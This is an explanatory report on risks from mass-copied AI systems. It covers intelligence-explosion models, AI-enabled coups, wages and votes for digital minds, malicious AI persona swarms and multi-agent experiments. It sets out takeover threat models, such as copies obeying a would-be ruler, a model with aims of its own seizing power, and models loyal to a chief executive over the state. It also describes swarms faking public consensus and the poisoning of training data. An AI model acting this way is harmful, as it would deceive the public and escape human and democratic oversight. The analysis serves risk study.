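Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would slow down.

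Chan and colleagues base their forecast on the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and each later one takes 24% less time than the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The 17 months start once AI systems do all of the research, and the calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data.

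The result depends heavily on its inputs. If λ stays at 1.40, the tenfold speed-up takes about 11 months with an r of 1.9 and about 27 months with an r of 1.2. The starting pace of algorithmic progress matters as much. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that include threefold a year for the main phase of training and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the speed-up would take about 29 months at the first rate and about 14 months at the second.

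The λ value of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ in Jones's equation is normally at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 puts r, the ratio of λ to β, just below 1, and the acceleration disappears. That correction is probably too severe. When software and effort both grow steadily, r equals software's growth rate divided by effort's, so historical data constrain r more tightly than they constrain λ or β individually. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

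Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. AI developers' computing power grew rapidly over the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, which could make the true r higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which could overstate or understate the effort.

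Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly against growth of a few per cent a year. Software that doubles every few months, with a workforce of millions, is far outside the range they have tested. r must also eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far away they are.

Chan and colleagues name three frictions besides the rising difficulty of research: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time no matter how many researchers are available. They judge that the evidence on all four is mixed but consistent with an explosion.

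### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a chip running an AI researcher cannot train a test model at the same time. Experiments already take up most of the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not end up in public products.

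In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power for experiments. They looked at how AI companies' use of researchers and computing power had responded to changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

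According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms would not change this, because they would increase what a given amount of computing power can do by the same factor for training runs and for experiments. But experiments may not need to grow this much, since researchers can already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones. If AI researchers got better at such predictions, they could test many more ideas with a fixed stock of chips.

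Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average of the growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. On that estimate, doubling labour while everything else stays fixed multiplies effort by about 2^(1/3), a rise of roughly 26%. For much larger increases in labour, the result depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If it replaces them poorly, each further doubling of the workforce adds less than 26%.

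Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable results instead. AI research partly suits this approach, because an agent can make a change and measure whether training gets faster. Biology suits it much less, so AI could improve quickly at AI research while remaining limited elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues model this case as an acceleration in narrow capabilities, which need not speed up the wider economy.

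### Tasks that AI researchers cannot do

If some part of the research is hard to automate, it limits the gains from progress on the rest. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces a cost of $100 to $50.50, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a growth spurt. It can look like the start of an explosion while that process is improving.

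People are currently one of these bottlenecks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without this waiting, each session could do up to five times as much work in the same period. Removing the people would therefore bring a large one-off gain, on top of whatever the loop produced.

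Progress outside software might also compensate for a weak feedback loop within it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software can help design chips, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these links together overcome diminishing returns.

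A made-up example with two sectors shows how the links combine. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of new software improvements by 0.7%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.4%. Suppose the same holds for chips, with the roles reversed. Neither sector would accelerate on its own, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, new improvements in each arrive 1.1% faster, so both growth rates rise.

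In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The speed of that advance is an assumption, and Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will stay difficult. The loops through chips and revenue are slower than the software loop because they require factories and data centres.

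### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation allows for duplicated work but sets no limit on the speed of research. With λ at 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes progress 10 times as fast, and multiplying it by 10,000 makes progress 100 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds the lack of a limit implausible. He imagines a robot factory that hires an enormous number of today's engineers. The factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

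Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort an organisation can use at once. Effective effort is the smaller of the available effort and this ceiling. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, the methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents.

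The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual conclusion holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the workforce is improving, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without raising it indefinitely.

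Trammell's idea applies to the earlier example, in which λ is 1, r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, if the company already has more AI researchers than it can use. If each doubling of the software raises the ceiling on how many it can use by 74%, the second doubling takes 10.9 months instead of 9.5. If the ceiling rises by 59%, every doubling takes 12 months. With a smaller rise, progress slows, however many more copies the chips could run.

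Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the ceiling when AI systems replace human researchers, because copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Copies also share biases, which would lower the ceiling even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein. A hundred Einsteins, he writes, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

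Nobody has yet estimated how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the inefficiency caused by crowding from the growing difficulty of the research. Most existing experiments on teams of agents use much smaller groups and shorter tasks.

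### The time each round takes

An improvement feeds back into research only after someone has built it into a system and deployed that system. Ord calls the time one full cycle takes the generation time. Jones's equation leaves it out and treats every improvement as taking effect at once.

Ord shows that this omission changes the mathematics. If each round always takes three months, the software can still improve faster than exponentially, because each round may bring a larger proportional gain than the last. But only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each brings a finite gain, so the software cannot become infinitely good by a fixed date. That would require the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems that double the speed of computers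 and therefore do their next round of work in half the time. If the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An agent can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but he expects the gains from such rewrites to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves. Designing a better main phase of training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

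The same issue affects the forecast of a tenfold speed-up, long before anything becomes infinite. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months or more. At that pace, a single run would have to produce about six doublings, or the AI researchers would have to make most of their improvements without a new run. Chan and colleagues mention two ways round the problem, improving one model repeatedly after its main training and making training itself more efficient, but they leave open how far either can go. Eth and Davidson considered systems that shorten the training time of each successor, though they did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

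If there is an explosion, Ord expects progress to start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI systems shorten the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the software approaches some limit. He does not find this reassuring, because AI researchers who made everything happen ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, even without further acceleration.

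### The strength of the loop today

All these models are most informative about a future in which AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. For this to happen, the response of research effort to better AI, multiplied by the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms and by r, has to exceed 1. In Chan and colleagues' case of full automation, effort grows in step with software, so the two responses multiply to 1 and the condition is that r exceeds 1.

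Cunningham and colleagues quantify this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, about three-fifths of what is needed. Over five points, a 15% gain per point doubles productivity, while a 9% gain raises it by 54%. They think the loop is strengthening, however, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

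Both percentages are rough. The 9% relies on what engineers report about their own productivity, which is weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing the small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The 15% depends on r and on growth rates that outsiders have to estimate. The main inputs to all of these models are in a similar state:

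| Quantity | Evidence so far | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Between 1.5-fold and 10-fold a year, depending on scale and on how much of the training process counts | Measured, with wide disagreement |
| Growth of research staff | Two- to threefold a year at leading companies | Measured from total headcount, which includes other staff |
| Computing power for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | Estimated by outsiders |
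| Computing power for running AI researchers | No public data on spending | Unknown |
| r | 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields | Estimated from counts of authors |
| Research effort grows in proportion to software | None for a fully automated company | Assumed |
| How well researchers can replace experiments | Inconclusive | Assumed |
| Ceiling on useful parallel research | Almost none | Assumed |
| Shortest possible generation time | Present training runs only | Assumed |

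Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies could supply much of the missing data, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. But even perfect data about the present would not establish whether an explosion will follow, because, as Ord shows, returns measured over a limited range might weaken or strengthen just beyond it.

Testing a single instance does not reveal any of the quantities in the table, because they describe how a whole research organisation responds when it gains more instances. A self-sustaining acceleration would therefore be a new risk by this report's criterion, although many of the dangers it would bring sooner, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, are already familiar.

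### Forecasts

Researchers disagree about when AI systems might begin to improve themselves repeatedly and whether this would lead to explosive growth. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees agreed that repeated self-improvement was possible but differed on its timing, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems with the most advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, which would hide much of the new workforce from the public.

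Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's total research effort would be 6.7 times what its staff supplied alone. Progress would then be 6.7 times as fast if λ were 1 and 2.6 times as fast if λ were 0.5.

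The only outside measurement of pace is of Anthropic, and it is lower than either figure. In November 2026, a METR team that included Cunningham and Whitfill assessed the company's progress. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and its internal AI systems were probably contributing. This is better evidence than a staff survey, but it does not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI was only one contributor and a narrow acceleration would appear first on well-specified tasks.

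The finding nevertheless moved forecasts. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The group's November 2026 update is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against relying on any single date, because past observations are noisy and a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

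## Political theory of institutions that depend on numbers of people

Several political and economic institutions work only because people are many, separate and slow to multiply. An army can refuse an unlawful order because thousands of people each have to decide whether to obey. Workers can earn more than bare subsistence partly because raising and training another worker takes years. No candidate can win an election by creating voters. Readers take a hundred similar opinions more seriously than one because they assume a hundred people hold them. Copies of an AI system could take people's places in all these institutions without being separate or slow to multiply. Most arguments about what would follow are theoretical, and only the one about faking popular opinion has much evidence from actual events.

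### Refusal as a check on power

A ruler who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to guard buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep paying salaries. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle, because a ruler who can staff an army or a civil service with copies of an AI system no longer needs many people's cooperation.

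Suppose 1,000 people must cooperate to carry out an order, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If copies of one model fill the same posts and all respond alike, the chance is 99%. This calculation overstates the contrast because soldiers watch what their comrades do, a single refusal rarely stops a coup, and copies with different instructions can respond differently.

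But a ruler with copies also has an advantage that no general has had, because the ruler could find out in private whether the model would obey and, with control of its training, change it if it refused. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), a list of tentative claims, points out that copying yields large datasets for predicting how identically motivated agents will behave.

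Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, fears that very few minds would end up deciding almost everything. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies that each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest models. That makes one to 15 models, which he rounds to ten minds. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument concerns copies that obey a person, but Kokotajlo also worries about copies that serve nobody's purposes, because developers do not yet know how to give a model the values they intend.

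A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how a government could come to depend on one model without anyone planning a coup. Police and armed forces will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. The leading companies are now only a few months apart. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace, and rivals' systems might not be good enough to defend against the leader's. The state would then rely on the leading company's model for protection against that same model. According to the post, if the company had trained the model to obey the chief executive instead of the chain of command, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents.

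*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* offers an answer to Kokotajlo's way of counting by separating three questions: how many organisations develop the leading models, how many provide them as a service, and how many people control what the running systems do. A few developers could license their models to many hosting companies, and one host could serve millions of users who each set their own tasks. A million copies that obey a million users are not one actor, even though they all have the same weights. According to the essay, development is becoming concentrated and services are consolidating, but many users still share control.

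A commenter objected that whoever has the model and the hardware can cut everyone else off, and expected this to happen once AI progress took off. The author replied that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but depends on its customers' money and so lets them run what they like. Contracts and laws could protect users further, much as they protect bank customers. The author conceded that a government could always nationalise AI, which would show that control had never been as dispersed as it seemed.

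Amazon's restraint lasts only as long as it needs customers. Kokotajlo expects that whoever controls all the AIs will not need people, and if so, the comparison fails. Dispersed control among ordinary users also offers no protection if the army is a single customer, because a state that runs 100,000 copies as soldiers directs all of them, whatever other copies are doing for other people. The essay therefore gives a good reason not to assume that ten models mean ten decision-makers in today's market, but it does not refute the argument about coups.

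Seizing power with AI would also be risky for the ruler. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noted that someone who does this has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. Such a coup would therefore make it easier for a model with aims of its own to take over.

Copying could also make a coup harder. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them in every position it held, and nobody could bribe or frighten individual copies into complying. Bostrom and Shulman write that exact copies could enforce either minority rights or tyrannical rule, and that either arrangement could be extremely stable. They want several parts of society to jointly supervise and control any autonomous military or security force. Planned Obsolescence considers keeping several companies equally capable, but a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

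Copying creates a new risk. An obedient AI instance in one government office has no fault to correct, and its obedience becomes dangerous only when copies fill so many posts that people can no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out. A developer could train its model to refuse unlawful orders, but someone outside the company would have to check that the developer had done this and that nobody changed the model later.

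### Wages

Employers need people too, and that need supports wages. In Hanson's story of the contract lawyer, copying continues until her trade pays about the lowest wage that any such upload will accept. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the reasoning to digital minds in general, meaning machines that have experiences and desires and can make their own decisions. If producers keep making these minds and their hardware until each mind earns only what it costs to run, wages fall towards that cost, which may be too little for a human to live on. They cite Hanson's later work on this point and a paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

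The mechanism is ordinary competition. Let w be the price of an hour of some kind of work and c the hourly cost of running a copy that can do it. While w is above c, an owner can profit by starting another copy. Each extra copy adds to the supply and lowers w, and owners stop adding copies when w = c. A person who takes k times as long as a copy can then earn at most c/k an hour. In Epoch AI's debugging example, the task would sell for the cost of running GPT-5 on it instead of what an engineer now earns for it.

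The argument assumes that customers accept a copy's work in place of a person's, that anyone may start copies, that owners compete, and that chipmakers can keep expanding supply at a steady cost. If one company owned the only capable model, it could charge slightly less than people do and keep the difference. If human-level work needs as much inference as Ord thinks possible, c starts above the human wage, and copies would displace few people until running costs fall.

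Hanson's uploads also choose whether to be copied, whereas the owner of a present-day AI system makes that choice and keeps the income. Requiring consent might not protect digital minds, because, as Bostrom and Shulman warn, a single unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers.

Economists usually answer fears about machines and wages by appealing to comparative advantage. They argue that people can earn a living at whatever they are least bad at, even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a copy can write 100 reports or give ten lessons, while a person can write one report or give one lesson. If chips are scarce and a report sells for $2, an hour of the copy's time is worth $200. Its owner will not use it for teaching unless a lesson pays more than $20, so a person can earn up to $20 an hour as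 a teacher. If chips are plentiful and a copy costs $2 an hour to run, competition drives the price of a lesson, and so the teacher's hourly wage, down to 20 cents. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while computing power is scarce, and Hanson assumes that it will not stay scarce.

Another answer is that most jobs combine tasks that depend on one another. If only people can do some of these tasks, or customers insist on a person, cheap copies make the human part more valuable. The same bottleneck limits growth in models of AI research, but here it benefits people for as long as such tasks remain. People would also pay less for what the copies produce. Food, housing and energy might not get cheaper, though, because they require natural resources that a growing population of copies would compete for.

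Copying creates a new risk in the sense that many copies of a model could lower a country's wages, which one instance cannot do, and no correction to the model would raise wages again. The mechanism is old, since power looms did much the same to handloom weavers. But copies of a general-purpose model could enter many trades at once, which would leave displaced workers fewer places to go. Governments could respond with taxes, transfers and wider ownership of the machines.

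### Votes and public money

Those remedies depend on voters, and copying could change who the voters are. No country currently lets AI systems vote. Shulman and Bostrom consider a future in which some digital minds have at least the moral status of people, so democratic principles entitle them to equal political rights. Minds that multiply quickly could become an enormous majority and control welfare payments and property law. In a country with 50 million human voters, anyone who could pay for 50 million and one like-minded copies could win every election.

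The same growth could exhaust a universal basic income, a regular payment that the state makes to everyone. If a government pays 100 million people $1,000 a month and 9.9 billion digital minds become eligible, the same budget would give each recipient $10 a month. Humans would not be helped either if the government spent the money wherever it did the most good. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

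*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two reasons for favouring digital minds: each might gain more from resources than any person could, or there might be more of them. This objection affects their moral conclusions more than the problem of voting, because votes are counted regardless of how much each voter stands to gain.

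Shulman and Bostrom judge possible remedies by asking whether people would accept them for themselves. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably limit the rate, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to put up enough money in advance to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to prevent elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, a person might have to share one vote with all their copies.

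Making copies share their original's vote removes the incentive to create them for an election, since a voter and 999 copies would still have one vote among them. The arrangement becomes less fair as the copies lead separate lives, because after 20 years a copy with its own work and friends would still have a thousandth of a vote. It also doesn't stop a company from gaining votes by building new minds, which have no original to share a vote with. In their later list, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

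Strict limits on copying would also block copies that people want for many purposes besides voting. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a post about democracy in Hanson's world of copied minds, expected that a rule of one vote per instance would severely restrict legal copying. Allowing copies but denying them votes would disenfranchise most of the population.

Bostrom and Shulman accept some inequality. For instance, a state might limit the political power of illegally made copies to discourage people from making them. This is hard to reconcile with their principle that how a mind came into existence should not affect its moral status. They answer that two beings can have equal moral status without being owed the same treatment in every respect.

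Digital minds might also protect human rights and property if their makers gave them the desire to. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a settlement in which digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. If total resources had grown a millionfold, humans would still have 100 times today's total. Shulman and Bostrom find such a compromise defensible, but they are less sure that it is right to secure a mind's consent by designing its preferences. The technique is also politically dangerous, since a party could use it to manufacture supporters.

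Any of these rules would need a way to count digital minds. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the propositions as too anthropomorphic, comparing them to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic categories no longer apply. Voting supports this criticism because instances are already hard to count, and anyone drawing up an electoral roll would have to decide whether a model in a million conversations was one voter, a million or none.

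Copied voters are the clearest case of a new risk. Each copy could vote lawfully and sincerely, so testing any one of them would reveal nothing wrong. Only legislators could remove the risk, by changing electoral law or the rules for creating minds.

### False crowds

Numbers can influence politics even without votes. People judge what others think partly by how many they hear saying it, and no electoral roll limits the number of accounts on a social network. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that a single operator could run thousands of AI personas and pass them off as a crowd. By a malicious swarm they mean a set of AI-controlled agents that:

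- keep lasting identities and memories;
- pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content;
- adapt to people's reactions in real time;
- need little human supervision;
- can work across several platforms.

Suppose 80 of 100 comments on a proposal support it, but one operator's agents wrote 70 of those. Only 10 of the 30 real people who commented support the proposal, so its real support is one third rather than 80%. Additional judgements add information only if people made them independently, so the 70 fake comments carry no more information than one. Readers who trust the apparent majority may repeat its opinion in their own comments, which adds real people to it.

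Fake crowds are much older than language models. In the best-known example, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts in 2016 to influence American politics. Research cited by Schroeder and colleagues found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human operators limited how cheaply and quickly it could adapt.

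AI could relax those limits. Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, but copies of one model can give each account its own style and schedule. The copies could also try many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best.

How much of this has happened is the subject of a follow-up on Africa. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of AI use:

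| Level | What the AI does | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | Documented in real campaigns |
| Coordinated personas | Maintains distinct identities that people still largely direct | Documented networks of fake accounts, some of which use AI |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets with less supervision | Mainly experiments and simulations |
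| Goal-revising swarm | Changes its own intermediate aims and reassigns tasks | Speculative |

The operators of one state-backed campaign published more articles after they adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Another report identified a pro-government network on X in Rwanda that used AI. Experiments have shown that small models on ordinary computers can write short political messages in the voices of different characters, though nobody has tested them in a coordinated campaign. These findings establish that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but not that it changes votes or makes people believe in a false majority.

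The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are intended mainly for the software that collects training text for language models. If developers train on them, this false crowd of websites could influence a model's answers without persuading any human readers.

The larger dangers are predictions by Schroeder and colleagues, who expect swarms to fake agreement, harass critics until they withdraw from public life, and make people doubt that anyone online is real. They say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and they note that people may turn to smaller communities and verified news outlets.

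Small online publics may be the most exposed to false personas. The African follow-up cites a snapshot of Twitter with 56,505 accounts identified as Malian, so 5,000 false personas would equal about 9% of that number. Across much of Africa, many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who influence national debate are online, and radio can carry online falsehoods to people without internet access. Models are weaker in many African languages, which hampers both propagandists and the software meant to detect them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect campaigns that combine AI with local human operators to arrive before autonomous swarms.

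The campaigns observed so far mostly enlarge an old risk. Testing one instance can show whether it will write propaganda, and the developer can then train the model to refuse, or can close the operator's account, unless the operator runs an open-weight model. A working swarm would be a new risk, because the number of messages and personas could deceive people even if each message were harmless and each persona plausible. Detecting it would require comparing many accounts, which in practice only the platforms can do.

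Platforms could also require proof that each account belongs to a person, but this might expose dissidents who need anonymity and exclude people without identity documents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest accounts that are verified but still anonymous to other users. They doubt voluntary measures will be enough, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Politicians may not force the platforms to act either, because some politicians use the same methods.

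## Experiments on whether more agents achieve more

Estimates of the AI workforce treat a million instances as a million workers, and growth models assume that extra researchers speed up research. Experiments on groups of agents can test part of this. Extra agents could help in three ways:

- They finish many independent jobs sooner. If one agent translates a letter in a minute, 1,000 agents translate 1,000 letters in a minute.
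- They make success at one hard job more likely, because many agents attempt it and one success is enough.
- They solve a problem together that no single agent could solve, by dividing the work and sharing what they find.

Few dispute that more agents achieve more on independent jobs. The agents don't have to cooperate, so their output grows in proportion to their number until jobs or chips run out. On single hard jobs, adding agents has produced results ranging from large gains to large losses in experiments.

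### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.02, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts succeed 87% of the time.

The gain across a set of tasks depends on how p varies between them. A model that solves 1% of tasks at the first attempt might have p = 0.01 on every task, or p = 0.02 on half of them and p = 0 on the rest.

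| Attempts per task | Solved if every task has p = 0.01 | Solved if half have p = 0.02 and half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

If the model has no chance at half the tasks, it can't solve more than 50% of them, however many attempts it gets. After ten attempts, its results would look almost the same whether it had this limit or could eventually solve nearly everything, so a small experiment can't show which would happen with a much larger number of copies.

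The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. A programmer can test code by running it, but a person with 100 different answers to a legal question has to choose one. Choosing the most common answer fails whenever the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than the formula assumes.

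Repeated attempts affect safety testing too. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time, it has a 90% chance of failing five test attempts in a row, yet an attacker who runs 100 instances will probably succeed at least once. Copying increases this risk without changing its kind, because evaluators who run enough attempts can estimate the model's success rate and calculate the chance of at least one success across any number of instances.

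### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Agents that work as a team have to divide the job and exchange messages, which uses computing power. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Anthropic's Claude Research, in which several instances of Claude search for information in parallel. Claude Research beat a single instance of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. The result does not show how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from the extra computing.

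In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four team designs, giving each the same total budget, tools and instructions. In the first design, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a leader with some direct discussion between agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

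| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change over all benchmarks and designs was −0.3%. Teams did well in finance because the work splits into separate parts. One agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, before the leader combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and made the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although each step was trivial and depended on the one before. The agents' messages used tokens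 that a single agent would have used for the task.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is at most a tendency. Single agents scored 63% on the office tasks, and agents that debated as equals still improved on that. The statistical link between the 45% ceiling and the number of agents is also no longer significant when Kim and colleagues allow for having only six benchmarks.

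The study shows that dividing a fixed token budget among agents often wastes it. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial, less than a twentieth of what GPT-5 typically used on METR's one-hour software tasks. A company with spare chips can give each new agent its own budget, and this experiment doesn't measure what that would add. Most of the teams had at most four agents. In a separate test of teams of up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

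Costs follow a similar pattern in software projects. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) is named after Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In the paper's experiments, agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight, while total token use kept rising with group size. These figures measure only cost, so a larger group could still be worth the money if it finished sooner or wrote better software.

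### How a group reaches an answer

Larger groups can also do worse because their members fail to agree. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and had the agents exchange guesses about the country. In their main experiment, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o talked in pairs, and accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell. The groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents, according to Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a summary from NTT Research, where Tanaka works.

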